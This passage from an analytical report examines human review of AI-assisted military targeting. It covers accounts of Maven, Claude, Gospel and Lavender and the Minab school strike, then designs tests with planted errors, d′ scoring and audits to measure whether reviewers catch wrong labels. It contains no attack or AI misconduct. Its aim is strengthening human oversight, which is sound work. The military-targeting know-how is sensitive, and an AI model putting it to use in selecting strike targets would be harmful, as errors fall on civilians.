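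Accounts differ on the role of Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic. According to Albergotti, it scans and summarises documents for Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder, drawing on earlier reports, wrote that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts may differ partly in wording, because a "point of interest" can become a "suggested target" when somebody adds it to a list.

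One thousand targets in a day matches the heavier workload above, but that doesn't mean each received 3.6 minutes of review. These accounts don't give the number of reviewers, and software may have suggested targets that nobody struck. Many of the thousand had probably also been under examination for a long time. Albergotti's sources describe "deliberate" targets, which staff choose in advance from lists compiled over decades and which military lawyers examine. Human reviewers would normally check them again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The total would count a base that analysts had studied for years the same as a vehicle that software found that morning.

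The accounts also leave out most of what the reviewer saw. They don't establish whether the screen showed the date of each source, the second most likely label or an object's track history. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, told Albergotti of the risk of relying too heavily on the machine and "short-circuiting critical human review". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September 2026 hearing told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. These warnings are informed, but they don't include measurements of how long reviewers took or how many wrong targets they rejected.

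Evidence from earlier operations is more about harm than about review. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early US use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which increased when AI was introduced into targeting. This is evidence against the claim that such software automatically makes strikes safer. It alone doesn't show that the software or its reviewers caused the increase, because the number of strikes and the rules for approving them may also have changed.

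### Gospel and Lavender

The argument about hurried reviews centres on two Israeli systems. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, gave journalists the 20-second figure mentioned earlier. They said this was often just long enough to confirm that the person was a man, and they put Lavender's error rate at roughly one in ten.

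The Israeli military disputes this account, and Kahn and colleagues doubt the timing. The military has described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and has said that analysts must examine each target independently. Israel's use of software to help find targets at great speed is well established, but the average review time, the number of suggestions officers rejected and the evidence on their screens are much less certain.

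If the anonymous officers are right, what they checked was as much of a problem as how little time they took. Confirming that a person is a man can catch a woman whom the system listed by mistake, but not a male civilian who has a fighter's old phone. An officer could do this check perfectly and still approve nearly all of the wrong classifications. A 20-second review would also satisfy ARI's five-second minimum.

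The reported 20-second reviews were of people flagged by Lavender, so that figure can't be used for Gospel, which flags buildings. The two tasks also require different evidence. A reviewer can compare a building with older pictures of it, if someone supplies them, but can't tell from a photograph whether a man belongs to an armed group.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab while children were still there. Airwars (2026) has recorded at least 157 deaths, 123 of them children. Munitions experts identified fragments at the site as parts of a US Tomahawk missile. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited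 in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

By mid-October, the United States had not published its findings. Officials told The New York Times in March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. They said officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the command, told Congress only that the incident "correlated with a US strike". Lawmakers say a general from outside the command submitted a first version of the full report in April, according to Egypt Independent (2026).

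The latest account of that report, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), relays a 15 October Bloomberg story reporting that the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The report is said to blame flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI.

In a separate inquiry, a United Nations fact-finding mission found in September "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime through indiscriminate attacks, including the one on the school. The mission described the school as clearly identifiable, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

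It remains unclear what AI did. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists for missing changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Their account and the reported finding of overreliance on AI could both be true, since people may have made the outdated entry and planners may later have trusted software to have checked it. Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. None of these accounts establishes that a classifier labelled the building as military.

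A sequence of dated satellite images could have exposed the error, but replaying a track would not have, because a building doesn't move. An image from before 2013 would have shown the building inside the base, and later ones would have shown the new wall and a separate entrance. Reuters, as cited by Airwars, found that the school's coloured walls were visible from 2018 and that images from the months before the strike showed playground markings. A reviewer could switch between two such images in a few seconds.

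The usual procedure may have made that comparison unlikely. Albergotti's sources say that reviewers who notice something odd can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel, but the sources don't know whether anyone did so for Minab. A reviewer who sees only a current picture and an outdated description has little reason to notice anything odd, so those who most need the comparison are unlikely to request it. Running the software on every fixed target before human review would solve that problem.

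A dated source record would have helped too, by showing that the description was older than the wall. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that AI targeting platforms can already flag the age of data and prompt further checks, so using old data was a preventable failure. However, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources described repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence. Senior officers allegedly ignored these warnings. If that is true, people might have ignored a date on the screen as well. A hard stop would have been more effective, unless someone had waived it for the whole list.

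The checks would have been much easier before the war. Suppose 400 of 1,000 targets had old entries, and each needed ten minutes with a recent image. The checks would take 4,000 minutes, more than the six reviewers have in a day. In peacetime, one analyst could finish them in about seven ten-hour days. There was time to do this, since the school had been behind its own wall for about ten years.

The people who maintained the list, the lawyers who examined it and the reviewers who checked it shortly before the strike could each have caught the mistake. If they all relied on the same database entry, they were like the two reviewers whose shared screen leaves out the decisive fact. Someone with a different source would have had a better chance. The school had a website with photographs of pupils in pink and white uniforms, and it appeared in a local business listing.

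## Testing whether the interface improves scrutiny

To test whether dated images, change lists and hard stops help reviewers reject more wrong labels, an evaluator can plant wrong labels among right ones in an exercise and count how many of each the reviewers reject. Records of real strikes rarely show whether reviewers have improved. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that nobody inside or outside the Maven programme can say how many of its identifications in the Iran campaign were correct.

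Military tests often don't measure whether an interface improves scrutiny. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, point out that testing has focused on the technical system and not on how it works with its operators. In a 2025 US Air Force trial, software took about eight seconds to propose ten ways of attacking a target, while human crews took 16 minutes to propose three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Some of the software's proposals, such as using an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, would not have worked. The speed and number of proposals don't show how many of the bad ones a crew would have noticed.

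### A test with known errors

The test compares four review screens, each used by a different group of reviewers. All four show the label, its confidence score and the latest image. The first shows only these. The second also lets reviewers replay the track. The third has a change list whose rows open stills and map positions. The fourth has the explanation recommended earlier, an enlarged detail of the image beside comparison pictures.

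The evaluator assigns reviewers to the groups at random, so the most experienced people don't all end up with the same screen. Each reviewer uses only one screen, because someone who had replayed the truck's journey would remember it when the same truck appeared in a change list. All groups need the same amount of training, which the teams in the last TADMUS experiment did not get.

If the replay and change-list groups both do better than the label-only group, it is probably because they had more information. Because both screens draw on the same record, comparing the replay and change-list groups shows whether the way the history is presented matters. The explanation is also worth testing separately. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

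The planted errors should be of several kinds, because each screen may help with some and not with others.

| Seeded error | How the evaluator creates it | Where a reviewer could find it | Screen most likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | Labels a truck loaded with drainpipes "missile launcher" | The full-resolution image | Explanation |
| Exchanged tracks | Swaps the track numbers of two similar trucks while trees hide them | Stills from before and after the gap | Change list |
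| Old data | Keeps a site listed as a military depot after it has become a builder's yard | The date of the entry | Change list |
| Misleading behaviour | Films a food-delivery truck that visits a depot, waits by the road and stops beside a house | What the driver does at the depot | Replay |

The evaluator should write down the last column before the test starts. If the change list helps only with drainpipes, it probably isn't working for the reason its designers intended.

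Correctly labeled test cases should include the same complications as mislabeled ones. If every case with a six-minute gap in tracking is an error, reviewers will soon learn to reject any case with a gap, and they will score well without comparing the trucks seen before and after it. Some real launchers should therefore disappear behind trees or visit a site with an old database entry. Where possible, the wrong labels should be mistakes the classifier has actually made, because errors that an evaluator invents may be too easy to spot.

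Some errors may be impossible to detect from the evidence. Guo and colleagues recommend first working out the best performance anyone could achieve with the available information. A rough substitute is to give a few experts the full record and unlimited time. If they catch 90 per cent of the wrong labels and the label-only group catches 60, a better screen can raise the detection rate by at most about 30 percentage points. Errors that even the experts miss are a reason to improve the record.

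Participants should be people who will do the job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 user studies and identified too little testing with intended users as one of the main problems. It recommends reporting participants' knowledge of the subject, AI and data analysis. In a targeting test, this information would show whether a result from imagery analysts is likely to apply to pilots.

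At three minutes each, 100 cases take a reviewer five hours, which the evaluator can split between two sessions. The cases should arrive at uneven intervals, while radio calls come in and a commander asks for answers. When a reviewer sends a case back, the exercise staff can supply another drone pass after ten minutes, if a drone would be free in a real operation. The evaluator scores the final decision. A case still unresolved at the end counts as a rejection, but the evaluator reports the number of these cases separately because each would tie up a drone.

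If ten of each reviewer's 100 labels are wrong, the test may overstate the share of errors reviewers would catch in real work. A good classifier would probably make fewer errors, and people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this effect among people labelling images. If only 2 per cent of labels were wrong, however, each reviewer would need 500 cases, or 25 hours, to see ten errors. A sensible compromise is to run the main test at 10 per cent, then repeat it at 2 per cent with only the best screen and the label-only screen.

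The order of the cases matters too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an AI agent. Some of the agent's programs failed visibly, and others had a hidden fault but passed the checks provided. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an obvious mistake makes people more careful only briefly. The evaluator should shuffle the cases and give no feedback until the end.

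### Why activity and confidence are poor substitutes

Neither logging what reviewers do on the screen nor asking them how well the interface works reliably shows which errors they catch, though both would be much easier than testing this directly.

Heavy use of basic replay in the 2005 experiment did not mean that it helped, and a low click count can even be a good sign. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent 62 per cent of the task without typing when they resolved a hidden fault, and 43 per cent when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, which a keystroke count would record as inactivity. The researchers also measured eye movements, heart activity and breathing, but none of these reliably distinguished success from failure.

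Viewing time looks more promising, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. But participants who found a fault then had to get it fixed, which probably accounts for some of the extra time. A slower interface also doesn't necessarily produce better decisions. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of words contained a particular theme. Those who explored the evidence without an AI recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle and those who received only a recommendation took 28.9, but their accuracy did not differ significantly.

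Confidence ratings are a worse measure of scrutiny. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed 43 hidden faults, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they resolved a fault and 3.5 when they missed one. However, these ratings mainly showed when a person had been more careful than usual. People who generally gave high ratings were not necessarily more thorough than those who gave low ones, so the ratings are unsuitable for comparing groups of different people.

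Another option is to pause the exercise and ask what reviewers know. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness* (2025) did this with a simulated military map on which software had identified possible targets. Users understood the situation best when labels on the map always showed the probabilities, rather than only when the user pointed at a dot. The test had few participants and included only two ways of showing uncertainty. Like compulsory questions, this method measures what reviewers know but not whether they use that knowledge when deciding.

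These measures are still worth collecting because they can help explain a result. If reviewers miss a swapped track, the log shows whether they opened the still from before the gap. If they didn't, the designers should make the still more prominent. If they opened it and thought the trucks matched, they may need a sharper image.

### Measuring discrimination

Scrutiny means rejecting wrong labels more readily than right ones, so the evaluator needs a measure that accounts for both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signal from noise, provides one. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

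The theory assumes that each label arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong labels arouse more on average, but the amounts overlap, since some wrong labels look fine and some right ones look odd. The reviewer rejects every label that arouses more suspicion than a certain threshold. The measure of discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong labels and for right ones:

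d′ = z(share of wrong labels rejected) − z(share of right labels rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on a normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 per cent gives 0, 84 per cent gives about 1, and 16 per cent gives about −1. A reviewer who rejects the same share of right labels as wrong ones has a d′ of 0, however strict they are.

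In the invented figures below, reviewers judge 1,000 labels, of which 100 are wrong. The "warning banner" is a message reminding reviewers that the classifier makes mistakes.

| Screen | Wrong labels rejected (of 100) | Right labels rejected (of 900) | d′ | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 30 | 45 (5%) | 1.12 | 885 |
| Change list | 60 | 90 (10%) | 1.53 | 870 |
| Warning banner | 60 | 171 (19%) | 1.13 | 789 |

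For the change list, d′ is z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.2533 − (−1.2816), or about 1.53. The change list and the banner both double the number of wrong labels that reviewers catch. But d′ with the banner is almost the same as with the label alone, so the banner makes reviewers more cautious without making them better at telling wrong labels from right ones.

The last column shows why overall accuracy is misleading here. Reviewers make fewer correct decisions with the change list than with the label alone, even though they discriminate better between correct and incorrect labels. Someone who approved all 1,000 labels without checking them would make 900 correct decisions, more than any of these groups.

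With the banner, reviewers catch 30 more wrong labels than with the label alone and reject 126 more right ones. This extra caution is worthwhile if approving a wrong label is more than 4.2 times as bad as rejecting a right one (126 ÷ 30). But a commander could probably get much the same effect by telling reviewers to be stricter, without buying a new interface. With the change list, reviewers catch the same 60 wrong labels as with the banner and reject 81 fewer right ones.

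The best threshold for rejecting a label depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how often labels are wrong. Suppose one label in ten is wrong, and approving a wrong label is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one. By the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a reviewer should then reject a label whenever the evidence is more likely if the label is wrong than if it is right. If approving a wrong label is 90 times as bad, the reviewer should reject even when the evidence is up to ten times as likely if the label is right.

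Benk and Miller's experiment shows that an interface can change how much evidence people require to say that something is present without making them better at telling whether it is. In the three designs in which the AI recommended an answer, participants needed less evidence to accept that a theme was present in a puzzle than people working without AI. The shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their knowledge had no effect on how much evidence they required. The puzzles were very different from targeting decisions. Each person also judged only 20 puzzles, so the experiment could have missed small differences in people's ability to tell whether a theme was present (d′).

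A single d′ doesn't show which kinds of error reviewers miss. They might catch every load of drainpipes and none of the swapped tracks, so the evaluator should also report the catch rate for each kind of error. If the exercise includes vehicles that the classifier labelled civilian, the evaluator should score those separately, because wrongly rejecting that label could lead to a strike on a civilian.

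If a reviewer rejects all ten wrong labels, the share is 1 and z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the total, which gives 10.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.95. Individual scores are also unstable, because rejecting seven wrong labels instead of six raises a reviewer's d′ by 0.27.

If reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the label, the evaluator can calculate a second score. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's, then compares how often the person accepted correct and incorrect advice. This avoids the problem in the West Point results, where cadets who already agreed with correct advice seem to have been counted as averse to it. Judging first may change how people review, so all four groups should do it or none should.

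### How many reviewers the test needs

Suppose reviewers catch 60 per cent of wrong labels with the label alone, and the force wants to know whether a change list raises this to 75 per cent. A common standard is 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level. This means that the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, and a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference if there is none. The number of decisions on wrong labels that each group needs is:

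n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.675 × 0.325) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25)]² ÷ (0.75 − 0.60)²

Here 0.675 is the average of the two catch rates, 1.96 comes from the chosen significance level, and 0.84 comes from the chosen power. The result is about 152 decisions per group.

That figure assumes that the decisions are independent, as if 152 people had each judged one wrong label. Ten decisions by one reviewer provide less information than ten by different people, because a reviewer who is careful with one label tends to be careful with the others. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, the evaluator multiplies the total by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. Each group then needs about 289 decisions, or 29 people judging ten wrong labels each, which makes 116 people for four groups.

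Each of the three comparisons between a new screen and the label alone could produce a false success by chance. Dividing the 5 per cent significance level between them is a simple correction, but it raises the requirement to 39 people per group, or 156 in all. The correlation has a larger effect. If it is 0.3 instead of 0.1, each group needs 57 people even before that correction, so the evaluator should estimate it from a pilot.

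Raising the number of wrong labels per person to 20 reduces the number of people needed in each group only from 29 to 23, and each person works twice as long. A force with few trained reviewers would do better to test fewer screens. Fifty-eight people are enough to compare the label alone with one alternative, but a test that splits them among four groups could easily miss a real improvement.

The 29 people in a group would also judge 2,610 correct labels, equivalent to about 264 independent decisions with the same correlation. The test would have a good chance of detecting a rise in mistaken rejections from 10 to 19 per cent, but not from 10 to 13. Results for each kind of error would be even less precise. For example, a group would make only about 72 decisions on swapped tracks, so the test would reliably detect only a difference of more than 20 percentage points.

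The cases also need variety. If every reviewer saw the same ten wrong labels, one truck whose label was unusually easy to recognize as wrong could distort the result. Using about 60 mislabeled cases, and showing each to about five reviewers in every group, would make the findings more likely to apply to new cases.

### Testing after the system is in use

A successful test can go out of date quickly. Kane and Chaudhry report that in 2024 Maven identified objects with 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that no newer public figures show whether the gap has closed. They call for experiments that measure operators' scrutiny at the pace of real operations, and for tests of each new version of the model.

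Airports have long tested security officers during their daily work, using software that projects pictures of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the officer notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed about 1.2 million of these pictures, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers who did well on them also did better when testers tried to smuggle in real prohibited items. However, officers caught 79 per cent of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected ones. Scores on errors planted in an exercise may therefore show which reviewers or interfaces do better but exaggerate how many real errors they catch.

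A military could not safely copy this method in live operations, because a reviewer might approve a planted "missile launcher" and a software fault could send that target to a weapon. Planted errors should be used only in exercises, on a network with no connection to the systems used for real strikes. Evaluators also need to replace the easy cases regularly. At the airport, scores rose over the four years, perhaps partly because officers had come to recognise the pictures, and it became harder to tell good officers from very good ones.

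Buser and colleagues found that an officer needed to see about 100 projected items for a reasonably reliable score, and an average of 214 for the higher standard recommended when a score has consequences for the officer. At ten wrong labels per exercise, a targeting reviewer would need more than 20 exercises to meet the higher standard. One exercise can help a force judge a screen, but it is a poor basis for disciplining a reviewer. The airport's system also didn't record false alarms properly, so the researchers could not calculate how well officers distinguished threats from harmless items. A force should record mistaken rejections of correct labels from the beginning.

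Audits of real cases can find errors that nobody thought to plant. Auditors should examine random samples of both accepted and rejected labels, without knowing what the reviewer decided. Suppose reviewers accept 850 labels and reject 150, and auditors check 100 of each, finding five wrong labels among the accepted ones and 40 among the rejected ones. Scaled to all 1,000 labels, these results suggest about 42 missed errors and 60 caught, a catch rate of 59 per cent. But with only five errors found in the accepted sample, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent, so auditors need to check many more accepted labels.

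Majority voting among auditors can cause more errors to be missed. If each of three auditors independently has a 40 per cent chance of spotting a certain kind of error, a majority will spot it only 35 per cent of the time. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* found that combining several people's judgements generally reduced errors, but did not reduce misses when only 10 per cent of the images were of the kind people were looking for. One auditor's doubt should be enough to start a closer examination.

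The hardest part of the test is learning the truth about a target. After a strike, burnt metal may not reveal whether a truck carried launch tubes or drainpipes, and an explosion could have come from fuel or a warhead. The people who knew may be dead or unwilling to talk to the force that attacked them. Analysts who assess the damage may start from the original label and describe the wreck as a destroyed launcher. If the reviewer rejected the label, the truck may drive away, and nobody finds out whether that decision was right.

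The cases in which the truth emerges are not typical, because journalists and investigators are more likely to examine a strike on a school in a town than one on a truck on a remote road. Auditors should therefore record "unknown" as a separate result. If they confirm 60 of 100 struck targets as correctly labelled, find five wrong and cannot determine the other 35, the error rate is between 5 and 40 per cent. Leaving out the unknown cases would give a misleadingly precise figure of about 8 per cent.

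Model updates can change which mistakes reviewers need to look for. A new classifier may stop confusing drainpipes with launch tubes but begin mislabelling cranes, and reviewers who have learned to look for pipes may miss the new errors. After each update, engineers can run the new version on stored cases and list every label that has changed. If the update introduces a new kind of error, or the screen has changed, reviewers need testing too. A test that shows fifteen reviewers ten wrong labels each would measure the share they catch to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to detect a fall from 75 to 55 per cent but not a small decline.

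US rules support much of this in principle. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) says that testing calibrated trust and human–machine teaming is critical during development. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational tests to evaluate how well users recognise and react to unexpected system behaviour. It also requires testers to reserve data that developers have not seen, and to plan for re-evaluation as the system changes. But the manual sets no pass mark for users' performance, and it does not apply to generative AI, so it would not cover a language model that writes summaries for reviewers.

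The department may also lack the staff to do this testing. Kane and Chaudhry report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the department's operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. A separate board can waive testing requirements that are not set by law.

### Acceptance criteria and signs of failure

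The force should set its criteria before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a developer whose interface fails to improve the catch rate can claim success by pointing to faster decisions or happier users. The thresholds below are examples for a test with about 29 people per group, not an official standard.

| Measure | Example of a pass |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected | At least 15 percentage points more than with the label alone, with a 95 per cent confidence interval entirely above zero |
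| Right labels rejected | An increase whose 95 per cent confidence interval stays below 10 points |
| Discrimination | A higher d′ than with the label alone, with a confidence interval entirely above zero |
| Kinds of error | No kind that reviewers catch less often than with the label alone; any apparent drop leads to a larger test of that kind |
| Workload | The same improvement on the busiest day the force expects |
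| Confidence when wrong | No higher than with the label alone |
| Errors that remain | Fewer wrong approvals per 1,000 labels than a limit set in advance |

The last criterion is necessary because an interface can greatly improve scrutiny and still be unacceptable. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and reviewers catch 75 of those, they approve the other 25. If they also reject 10 per cent of the correct labels, about 3 per cent of the labels they approve are wrong. Commanders and lawyers have to decide whether that error rate is tolerable, given the type of target and the people nearby. If it isn't, the force needs a better classifier, more evidence or fewer proposed targets.

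Once the system is in use, a fall in rejections may mean that the classifier has improved, but it is a sign of failure if audits keep finding as many wrong labels among the approved ones. A rise in rejections is equally suspect if rejections of correct labels rise just as much, as with the warning banner. Near-perfect exercise scores probably mean that the planted errors have become too easy or too familiar. It is also a warning sign if senior officers waive almost every hard stop.

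The force should decide in advance what it will do when one of these signs appears. It could halve the number of cases per reviewer, return to the last version that passed, or have an analyst who hasn't seen the label identify the target independently. If wrong approvals exceed the limit, the force should stop using the system's labels to propose strikes until a new test shows that reviewers can catch the errors.
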